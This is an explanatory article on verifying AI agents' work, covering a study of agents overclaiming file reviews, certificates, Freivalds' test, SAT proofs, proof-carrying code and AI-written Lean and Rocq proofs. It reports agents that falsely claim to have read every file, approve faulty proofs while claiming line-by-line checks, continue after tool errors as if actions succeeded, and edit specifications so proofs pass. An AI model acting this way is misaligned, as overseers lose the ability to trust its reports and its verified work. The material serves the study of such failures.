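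Agents left files unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. This figure ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The way reports were misleading also varied by model. Grok-4.6's reports explicitly claimed a full review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but didn't mention the gap in another 54.

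In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra made a subtler claim, that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but a program can compile a file without the agent seeing its contents, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules.

Once the measuring program exists, it can compare "I read all 240 files" with a transcript almost instantly. But the check only helps if somebody runs it, and the agents had no warning that anyone would. Reading the whole proof collection means processing about 380,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models work with, while an agent can claim to have read it in one short sentence whether or not it did. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training also rewards the appearance of finished work, but they didn't test this.

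Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Part of that difference may come from pooling the five jobs, if false claims were more common where the defects were harder to find. But reading clearly matters, since agents reported 83% of the defects when all the evidence had appeared in their tool results and 2% when it hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew there might be more to find.

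The researchers also compared 600 runs in which agents had to use subagents with 600 in which they couldn't. Agents left files unopened in 195 of the runs with subagents and 342 of the runs without. But incomplete reviews were even less likely to come with a warning when agents used subagents, and 94% of those runs were misleading, compared with 81% without subagents. Across all runs, delegation still reduced misleading reports from 46% to about 31%.

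An agent can pass the coverage check without reading everything it claims to have read. Among the runs that opened every file, 18% received less than half of the distinct lines. GPT-5.6-sol passed and wrote that it had read all 240 proofs, although it had received only 57% of the lines. Even a complete transcript can't show that an agent examined what it opened. In some runs, a model given a single faulty proof to sign off restated the faulty step in its correct form, claimed to have checked the argument line by line, and approved the proof.

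The 67.9% figure comes from the transcripts alone, but the 80.4% depends on the model that judged the reports, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases, and most of the disagreements were about whether a report claimed a full review or just didn't mention that the review was incomplete, both of which count as misleading. Random variation in the judge therefore isn't a serious problem, but the judge could still be consistently wrong, and it comes from the same company as three of the models it judged.

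The choice of jobs is a bigger limitation. There are only five, and the researchers designed them to require thorough reading because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The percentages therefore describe long, tedious reviews, not agents' work in general. The researchers also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement because the researchers share the files only with vetted groups, to keep them out of future training data.

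### Counts

The best way to check a number in a report is to recount from the source. This requires deciding what to count, and the agent may have decided differently from the reader.

ThinkingBox shows how much a completion rate can depend on the definition of "completed". Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed 94% of the 507 workflows at least once in 20 attempts, but only 13% of them every time. Its average success rate over all attempts was 57%. All three figures are correct, and "completed" in a report could refer to any of them.

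Agents are especially likely to report attempts as successes. Suppose the payroll migration script sent 1,204 insert commands, and the new database rejected six of them because of malformed dates. If the script counts each command when it sends it, it will print "1,204 of 1,204", and the agent will copy this into its report in good faith. Failed attempts are common. In ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 made about ten tool calls per run, and on average 1.7 of them returned an error. Li and colleagues found that the most common kind of failure, accounting for 80% of failed runs for the average model, was not recovering from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked.

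An administrator who wants to check the migration should query the new table directly, because rerunning the agent's script or adding up the lines in its output would repeat the mistake.

The total needs to be checked as carefully as the number before it. If the script selected only active employees and left out 30 people on unpaid leave, then "1,204 of 1,204" covers everyone on the script's list but not all 1,234 people on the company's payroll. To catch this, the administrator has to get the total from another source, such as the personnel department. People can make the same mistake when they repeat published figures. In OverclaimBench, agents' reports were misleading in 80% of incomplete reviews and 55% of all 1,140 runs, but someone might quote the 80% as if it applied to every run.

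A computer can usually go through every item in a mechanical count, so there's little reason to sample. Agreeing on a definition takes the most effort, but the agent can handle most of that by supplying the exact query behind each number. The reader can then see what the agent counted and rerun the query.

### Parses

A parser reads a file according to a grammar, a set of rules for how symbols may fit together. In JSON, a common format for configuration files, a comma must separate two fields but can't follow the last one. If a file breaks a rule, the parser stops and reports where. A schema adds rules about the fields and their values, such as a value's type or permitted range.

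Suppose the schema for the payroll service requires a piece of text for the database host, a whole number from 1 to 31 for the pay day, and a positive number for the overtime rate. The agent writes this file:

```
{
  "database_host": "payroll-test",
  "pay_day": 28,
  "overtime_rate": 15
}
```

The file parses and satisfies the schema. But the host is set to the test server, and the overtime rate is ten times the correct value of 1.5, so the company would overpay for every hour of overtime.

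A stricter schema would catch some wrong rates. If it capped the overtime rate at 3, the validator would reject 15 but still accept 1.2. To catch every wrong rate, the schema would have to permit only the right one. Somebody would have to know the right rate already and update the schema whenever the rate changed, making the schema a second copy of the configuration file.

Schemas also have gaps that their authors may not notice. JSON Schema, the usual language for writing them, allows unknown fields unless the author forbids them. If the overtime rate is optional and the agent misspells it as "overtime_rte", the file passes and the service uses its default rate without warning. A file may also contain the same field twice. Some programs use the first value and others the last, so the validator and the payroll service can read different overtime rates. A company can avoid this mismatch by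 using the same parser for both.

An agent's tool calls also have to parse, but a call that parses can still ask for the wrong thing. In ThinkingBox, about 10% of the average model's failures were cases in which a call that changes data succeeded but left the wrong result, for instance because the agent had updated the wrong record. For OpenAI's o3-pro, the figure was 28%.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

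Recounting a table or rerunning a test suite repeats work the agent has already done. Some calculations can be checked faster than they can be redone, and matrix multiplication is the standard example.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, the schoolbook method combines a row of *A* with a column of *B* for every entry of the result. That takes *n* multiplications for each of *n*² entries, or *n*³ altogether. Suppose an agent reports that the product is *C*. A checker could multiply *A* by *B* again and compare, but a test devised by the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s takes far less work:

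1. Pick a column *r* of *n* random numbers, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, and then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two answers differ, and otherwise accept it.

In each round, the checker multiplies a matrix by a single column three times, taking about *n*² steps each time, and never multiplies two matrices together.

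For example, suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent reports 51 as the last entry. If *r* is (0, 1), then *Br* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50). The agent's matrix times *r* is (22, 51), so the test rejects it. If *r* is (1, 0), both sides give (19, 43) and the test misses the error. Two of the four possible choices of *r* expose the error.

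The test always accepts a correct product, because *A*(*Br*) and (*AB*)*r* are the same thing. To see why it catches a wrong one at least half the time, let *D* be the difference between *AB* and *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one entry that isn't zero, say in row *i* and column *j*. The test accepts *C* only if *Dr* is zero everywhere, and entry *i* of *Dr* is

*D*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ + (terms that don't involve *r*ⱼ).

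If all the random numbers except *r*ⱼ are fixed, changing *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the sum by *D*ᵢⱼ, which isn't zero. The sum can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values, so the probability of a false pass is at most 1/2.

After *k* rounds of Freivalds' test with fresh random numbers, the chance of accepting a wrong matrix product is at most 1/2ᵏ, or 1 in 1,048,576 for twenty rounds. This holds even if only one entry is wrong, because the test mixes every entry into the comparison. With *n* = 10,000, the product has 100 million entries, and a checker who recomputed a few of them at random would almost certainly miss a single mistake. Recomputing the whole product by the schoolbook method takes 10¹² steps at that size, while twenty rounds of the test take about 6 × 10⁹, roughly 170 times fewer.

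The schoolbook method isn't the fastest, however. In 1969 Volker Strassen found one that needs about *n*^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. Many expected the true minimum to be 2. If it were, multiplying large enough matrices again would take hardly more work than the test.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains two results that OpenAI released in October and November 2026. The October paper gave a method with an exponent of 9/4, and outside mathematicians have since proved that result in other ways. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presents it with an explicit algorithm. The November paper gives a proof that no method can reach a smaller exponent, and OpenAI has formalised the exponent in Lean. The paper also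 states that multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every *n*, not counting additions, but the Lean version doesn't cover this bound. Checking a product with one round of Freivalds' test takes on the order of *n*² steps, so by the paper's bound, computing the product takes more steps than checking it, by a factor that grows like the fourth root of *n*.

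The theorem has little bearing on matrices of ordinary size. Twenty rounds take about 60*n*² steps, which is less than *n*^(9/4)/2 only when *n* is above roughly 200 million. The test is worth using for smaller matrices because the methods people actually run are much slower than the theoretical minimum. Maier notes that the new result doesn't change practical computing.

When the product *C* comes from an agent, the checker has to pick the random numbers after receiving *C* and keep them from the agent, because an agent that knew *r* in advance could construct a wrong matrix that passes. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers usually round decimal numbers, so the two sides of the comparison can differ slightly even when the product is right. The checker then has to tolerate small differences, and an error within that tolerance will pass however many rounds it runs.

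## Answers that come with a certificate

Freivalds' test needs only the computed matrix from the agent. For many other claims, the agent can make the check easier by doing extra work to produce a certificate, which it submits with its answer.

Suppose an agent reports that 29 is the greatest common divisor of 899 and 493, meaning the largest whole number that divides both. Two divisions show that it is a common divisor, since 899 = 29 × 31 and 493 = 29 × 17. They don't show that it is the greatest. For that, the agent supplies two more numbers, −6 and 11, and the reader confirms that

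899 × (−6) + 493 × 11 = −5,394 + 5,423 = 29.

Any number that divides both 899 and 493 also divides any multiple of either, so it divides this sum, which is 29. Therefore, no common divisor of 899 and 493 is larger than 29.

The reader has to check both the divisions and the sum. If the agent had wrongly reported 58, it could have offered −12 and 22, which give 58, but 58 doesn't divide 899. If it had wrongly reported 1, then 1 would divide both numbers, but no pair of whole numbers would give a sum of 1, because every sum of this kind is a multiple of 29.

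The agent can find −6 and 11 with an extended version of Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats the division with the remainders (406, 87, 58, 29, 0), recording how each one arises from the original pair. The reader can check the answer without knowing this method or why numbers like −6 and 11 always exist. The certificate's main benefit here is that the reader can trust the answer without trusting the program that found it. It saves little time, because Euclid's algorithm is already fast.

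*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the general definition. An ordinary program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y*. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness *w*, and a separate checker accepts the triple (*x*, *y*, *w*) only if *w* proves that *y* is correct for *x*. The checker must be simple, and the user must find it easy to understand why *w* proves the answer.

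Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to this idea through an embarrassing bug in their software library, LEDA. Since 1991 the library had included a program that decided whether a network can be drawn without any lines crossing. The algorithm was well known and mathematicians had proved it correct. In 1993 a researcher sent them a drawing, with no crossings, of a network that the program had said couldn't be drawn that way. They needed several days to find the mistake, which was in the code and not in the algorithm. The later version returns a drawing plan if the answer is yes, and if the answer is no, it identifies a part of the network that can't be drawn without a crossing.

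### Two servers, then three

Another of their examples is deciding whether a graph is bipartite. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines. It is bipartite if you can colour every point red or green so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Suppose the payroll company has two servers, and certain pairs of jobs can't share one. If each job is a point and a line joins each pair that can't share a server, the jobs can be split between the two servers exactly when the graph is bipartite.

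If the agent says the jobs fit, its certificate is the two-colouring, a list of each job's server. The checker goes through the conflicts once and confirms that the two jobs in each are on different servers.

If the agent says the jobs don't fit on two servers, its certificate is an odd cycle of conflicts. For instance, job A might conflict with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A. If A goes on server 1, then B must go on server 2, C on 1, D on 2 and E on 1, but E conflicts with A. The checker only has to confirm that the five conflicts are on the company's list and that five is odd. Every graph that isn't bipartite contains an odd cycle, so an agent can always supply one of the two certificates.

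Now suppose the company buys a third server. If the jobs fit on three servers, a list of assignments still proves it, but if they don't, the agent may have no short certificate to give. Four jobs that all conflict with one another would be a short certificate, but some sets of jobs contain no such group and still don't fit. The agent could list every possible assignment with a conflict that rules it out, but with 50 jobs that list would have 3⁵⁰ entries, more than 10²³.

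Computer scientists classify yes-or-no problems by which of their answers have short certificates. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check quickly, and no certificate passes when the answer is "no". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. A problem is in co-NP if the same is true with "yes" and "no" swapped.

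Fitting jobs on two servers is in both NP and co-NP. Fitting them on three is in NP, and most researchers expect that it is not in co-NP, but nobody has proved this. If it were in co-NP, every problem in NP would be too, because each can be translated into a question about three servers. The search for passwords has the same difficulty, since one file can show that a password is present but not that there are none. An odd cycle is a short proof that the jobs cannot fit on two servers, but with three servers there may sometimes be no proof much shorter than a long search.

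### Proofs that no solution exists

Even a long certificate can be worth having. A SAT solver is a program that takes a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of several things to be true, and looks for a way to satisfy them all. People use SAT solvers to check chip designs, plan schedules and settle mathematical questions, and the three-server problem is easy to write in this form. When a solver finds a solution, anyone can check it against the list. Modern solvers can also write out a proof when they report that no solution exists, so the reader doesn't have to trust a large, heavily optimised program.

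A small example shows how a checker reads such a proof. Suppose an agent claims that no choice of settings satisfies these four rules:

1. Caching is on or encryption is on.
2. Caching is on or encryption is off.
3. Caching is off or encryption is on.
4. Caching is off or encryption is off.

The proof has two lines. The first adds a new rule, "caching is on". To check it, the checker assumes caching is off. Rule 1 then forces encryption on and rule 2 forces it off, which is a contradiction, so the checker accepts the new rule. The second line is an empty rule, which nothing can satisfy. With caching on, rule 3 forces encryption on and rule 4 forces it off. The checker made no assumption this time, so the contradiction comes from the four rules themselves, and the claim is true.

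Real proofs work the same way, with millions of lines or more. The checker never guesses, because it only follows consequences that leave a single possibility. The usual format, DRAT, also includes lines that mark which rules the checker can discard. It permits some new rules that don't follow from the old ones, provided they could never make a solvable list unsolvable.

The best-known of these proofs concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, such as 3, 4 and 5, with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked how far someone can colour the whole numbers from 1 up in red and blue without giving all three members of a triple the same colour. This is possible up to 7,824 but not 7,825. The certificate for 7,824 is a list of colours, one bit each, that takes up less than a kilobyte, while the proof that 7,825 is impossible takes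 up almost 200 terabytes.

The solver took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof is enormous, but it is far smaller than a list of all the colourings would be, because the number of colourings has over 2,300 digits. The three also published a 68-gigabyte compressed version, from which anyone with enough computing power can rebuild and check the whole proof.

A SAT proof shows only that a list of conditions has no solution, not that the list correctly describes Pythagorean triples. Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later proved that the translation of the problem into those conditions was correct, using Coq, a proof checker since renamed Rocq.

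The length of a certificate also depends on the kinds of step the checker allows. For example, *n* + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only *n* holes. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that proofs of this obvious fact grow exponentially with *n* in a basic proof system called resolution. Stephen Cook had already found short proofs in a system that lets the prover introduce new definitions. So an agent that can't produce a short certificate may just need a different proof system.

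### Code that carries its own proof

The payroll agent's claim that its new routine "never reads outside its buffer" also says that something doesn't exist, in this case a harmful input. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how a supplier of code can certify this sort of claim. They call the method proof-carrying code. Their host is an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that can access all of the machine's memory, and it wants to run a program from somebody it doesn't trust. The method has five steps:

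1. The host publishes a safety policy. This contains rules that turn any program into a set of conditions, axioms that a proof may use, and a precondition, which is what the host promises about the machine when it starts the program.
2. A program called the verification-condition generator applies those rules to the supplier's code. It works backwards from the last instruction. For each read it adds the condition that the address is readable, and for each write that it is writable. At a branch, it requires the conditions for whichever path the program takes. The result is one logical formula, which states that if the precondition holds, every read and write is allowed.
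3. The supplier proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code.
4. The host derives the formula again from the code it received, and a small checker confirms that the attached proof really proves it.
5. The host runs the code directly, without any checks while it runs.

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each user has a tag and a piece of data. A user's code may read both, but it may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. The sample program uses seven instructions to read the data and the tag, add 1 to the data, and write the result back unless the tag is zero. The generator turns this program into a formula for what must be proved, which is that the tag and data are readable and that the data is writable if the tag isn't zero. The precondition guarantees exactly this, so the proof is short, and the host's checker validated it in 1.4 milliseconds.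 The checker is about five pages of C code, and Necula and Lee thought that anyone who distrusted it could easily write their own.

Because the host derives the formula itself, it doesn't matter who handled the code on the way. If someone changes an instruction, the formula will probably change too, and the old proof will fail. If the proof still passes, the altered code still obeys the policy. A digital signature gives weaker assurance because it shows only who supplied the code, and people can sign unsafe programs.

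Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that look at each packet of data arriving from the network and decide whether an application wants it. They wrote four in the machine language of the DEC Alpha processor and ran them on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. (IP, ARP and TCP in the table are network protocols.)

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together | Time to check the proof |
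|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The standard method at the time interpreted each filter and checked every step as it ran, which made filters about ten times slower than the certified ones. The certified filters also ran about 25% faster than filters with safety checks inserted into their machine code. Checking a proof takes time up front, so a certified filter saves time overall only if it runs often enough. The certified filter for TCP packets overtook the interpreted version after 1,200 packets, a version in the safe language Modula-3 after 10,500, and the version with inserted checks after 28,000. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took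 less than half a minute.

Those figures count only the host's time. The supplier's theorem prover needed 5 to 10 seconds for each proof, thousands of times as long as the host needed to check it. The certified filter made up for its checking time after 1,200 packets, so it saved about 1.4 microseconds per packet compared with the interpreter. At that rate, the filter would need one to two hours of traffic to make up for the supplier's time as well, if time on the two machines counts equally. That's still worthwhile for a filter that runs for months, and the supplier has to produce the proof only once, however many hosts use it.

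### What the host still has to trust

The policy for the packet filters covers memory access and guarantees that a filter stops, so a filter that rejects every packet satisfies it. The policy also relies on a simplified model of the processor that leaves out timing and the cache (a small, fast memory that holds recently used data). Necula and Lee reasonably judged these irrelevant to packet filters in 1996. A proof about memory access in this model wouldn't stop Spectre, a family of attacks published in 2018 in which a program uses the cache and the processor's timing to work out data it has no permission to read.

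The verification-condition generator is also part of the trusted base. If it omitted a condition for one type of write instruction, a supplier could attach a valid proof to a program that overwrites the kernel's memory. The five-page checker would accept the proof because it would be correct for the formula the generator produced. Andrew Appel pointed out in 2001 that the generator in a later commercial system was 23,000 lines of C. He proposed removing the generator and proving safety directly from a logical description of the processor, which makes the trusted base smaller but the proofs much longer.

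Necula and Lee named the automatic production of proofs as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use of their method. Their filters contained no loops, and their prover could handle most of them without help. But when they certified a 39-instruction checksum program with a loop, they had to write the loop invariant by hand. A loop invariant is a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats, and finding one often takes some insight. Checking the finished proof took only 3.6 milliseconds.

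In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof of seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, after roughly 20 person-years of work on the proof and its tools. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to the effort such proofs take than to any limit of the theory.

### When an agent writes the proof

Language models have changed this quickly. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code that meets each one, with a proof that it does. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, whose tools find much of the proof automatically, 44% in Verus, a similar system for Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the writer has to spell out more of the proof. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with up to 50 attempts and a tool for searching Lean's library,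 solved 95% of a sample of 423 Lean specifications from the same benchmark.

Most of these problems are small, but the same has happened with real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure, whereas the fuzz tests had covered only a sample of inputs.

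The proofs total about 180 million lines, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Finding such bugs may be the best reason to ask for a proof even if nobody reads it, since an agent can't finish a proof for code that breaks the rule.

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents also verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal, the encrypted messaging app, down to the machine instructions, in over three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the total at about 6.5 million lines and adds that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library.

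Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) give the fullest account of what such a project takes in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of source code. The project took 102 days and produced a proof of about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for every line of the kernel. The comparison with seL4 is inexact, because the 2009 proof assumed that the compiler and start-up code were correct, while the xv6 proof covers the compiled bytes, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could use methods that didn't exist in 2009. But these differences can't fully explain the drop from decades of labour to months.

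Nobody had to read the 1.6 million lines, because Rocq checks them. Agents also do work that people wouldn't. Changing one line of the kernel and recompiling can shift addresses throughout the program and break proofs everywhere, and each time this happened, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. The two researchers still designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

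Their proof also does roughly what Appel wanted. It has no separate condition generator to trust, because it starts from the official formal description of the RISC-V processor design and the exact bytes of the kernel. That description itself had a bug, which allowed one processor core to revive a memory mapping that another core had just removed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the bug because it kept them from completing a proof. That was lucky, since a mistake in the description could just as well have let a false proof through.

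Bugs that a proof doesn't cover can also appear later. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) presents a version of the compression library zlib that an AI wrote and proved correct. The theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gibibyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back the original. When a programmer ran the verified code 105 million times on generated inputs, the code itself produced no memory errors, but the tests found two bugs outside the proof. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program relies on.

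*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security programs that agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. It estimates that the cost of this level of assurance has fallen by a factor of 20 to 40. But two of the programs had bugs even though their proofs were valid, because nobody had specified the properties these bugs violated. One program encoded data correctly for only one of the settings it was supposed to support, and another mixed up the order of the data when deriving an encryption key.

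Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs get easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. Their employer sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the xv6 project supports it. Changing a specification was the slowest part of that project. Each round of revision took about an hour, and it often took many rounds to find out what the specification should have been.

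Proofs also still take effort to produce. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole verified software projects, found that successful and unfinished runs contained similar amounts of ordinary code, but successful runs had about twice as much proof. Agents settled on a design early. When they got stuck on a proof, they kept working on it instead of rewriting the code to make it easier to verify, as a human expert might.

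Early in the xv6 project, when a function's specification and proof were in the same file, agents sometimes took a worse shortcut and changed the specification to make the proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then put them in separate files and made clear which ones an agent could edit. Even so, one theorem about surviving a power failure assumed that the disk returned to its factory state at every restart, so it gave no assurance that users' files would survive. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They found out near the end, when they asked whether they could archive the finished projects and the agent replied that this one wasn't finished.

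## Formal proofs and whether they prove the right statement

A proof assistant is a program that checks, step by step, proofs that people or agents write in a formal language. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used one called Rocq for xv6, but most mathematicians who use a proof assistant choose Lean. Until recently such proofs took years. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic generated 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem.

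Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long. Nobody reads proofs of that length, since at ten seconds a line, one person would need about 25 working years to read this one. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release.

### How a program checks a proof nobody has read

In Lean, only the kernel determines what counts as proved. The agent, the editor and the search programs called tactics help build a proof object, a complete record of the argument, which the kernel then checks. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that the proof object is a certificate, like the proofs in proof-carrying code, so nobody has to trust the search that produced it.

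In Lean, every expression has a type. The type of 12 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B.

Suppose the library contains a proof *f* that every number divisible by 4 is even, and an agent has a proof *a* that 12 is divisible by 4. The agent applies *f* to 12 and *a*. The kernel confirms that *a* has the type *f* requires and accepts the whole expression as a proof that 12 is even. If *a* proved only that 12 is divisible by 3, the types wouldn't match and the kernel would reject the expression.

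At each step, the checker compares a few expressions by fixed rules, whatever the theorem is about. A longer proof mostly needs more comparisons of the same kind, but some steps involve a lot of calculation. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that a proof can be two symbols long and leave the kernel to compute the answer. Five modules of the Riemann proof contained calculations so long that one checker, lean4lean, stopped at its default limit. They passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

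"It is proved in Lean" combines several claims. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, separated them into four questions in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, eight days before Alpöge's release. The communities used them as their criteria:

1. The formal statement is the right one.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other.
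4. The resulting proof is valid.

Computers can do nearly all the work for the last three, but the first needs a person who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean.

### The two lines that people had to read

Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis is two lines long. In words, it states that for every complex number *s*, if

- ζ(*s*) = 0,
- *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and
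- *s* is not 1,

then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The second condition sets aside −2, −4, −6 and so on, where mathematicians already knew that ζ is zero. The third is there because ζ has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere.

A small slip here could make the statement false. If the definition had −2(*n* + 2) in place of −2(*n* + 1), it would no longer exclude −2, which is a zero of ζ whose real part is not 1/2.

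The two lines are short only because Mathlib already defines ζ, complex numbers and everything beneath them. According to Sutherland's logs, stating the five main theorems in Alpöge's release takes 51,692 definitions and lemmas from Lean and Mathlib, about 3.5% of the 1.47 million in the full proof. The formal statement of the hypothesis comes from Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They published it more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. In the same project, they also proved a classical theorem about prime numbers, which is a good test because a badly wrong definition would probably have obstructed that proof.

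Most formal statements have had much less scrutiny. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but no agent could prove it without exploiting a bug.

Other slips leave a statement that is true and far too easy. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three formal versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included.)

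| Formal version, for a continuous function *f* on a compact set *K* | Is it true? | Can an agent prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| If *K* is not empty, some *x* in *K* has *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K* | Yes, and this is the theorem | Yes |
| The same, without "if *K* is not empty" | No, because an empty set has no *x* | No |
| For every *y* in *K*, some *x* in *K* has *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | Yes, trivially: take *x* = *y* | Yes, in a line or so |

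A valid proof therefore rules out the second version but not the third. The same reasoning applies to much bigger theorems. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which states that every such group is on a certain list. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions specify the list, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most exotic entries carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

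That is good evidence against one kind of error, because a definition that described the wrong group would leave the right one off the list and make the theorem false. But a definition that included too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would still pass, so someone still has to read the 5,600 lines.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code. For around 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in itself.

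OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorems. Buzzard got the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were finished. The false pass happens when a reader sees a paper with a folder of valid Lean code and assumes that the code proves the paper's main theorems.

Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that people still hadn't done his tests for many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect failures. The delay isn't surprising, because OpenAI's model spent only about three hours of computing on each result, while comparing a statement with a paper takes someone who knows both Lean and the subject. If each comparison took an hour, checking all 290 would take one expert about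 seven weeks of full-time work.

Whether one of these papers has Lean code is still informative. OpenAI has withdrawn three of them because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

### From source code to a checked proof

Compiling Lean code turns it into proof objects. A successful build means little if it skipped the file that contains the main theorem, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks whether the build includes that file. Compiling can also require a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He worked in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, because compiling Lean code can run other code that its author put in it.

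The Riemann proof has 175,187 modules. Dozens of people compiled them and got the same exported file, which contains only the raw proof, so a checker can read it without running any of the author's code.

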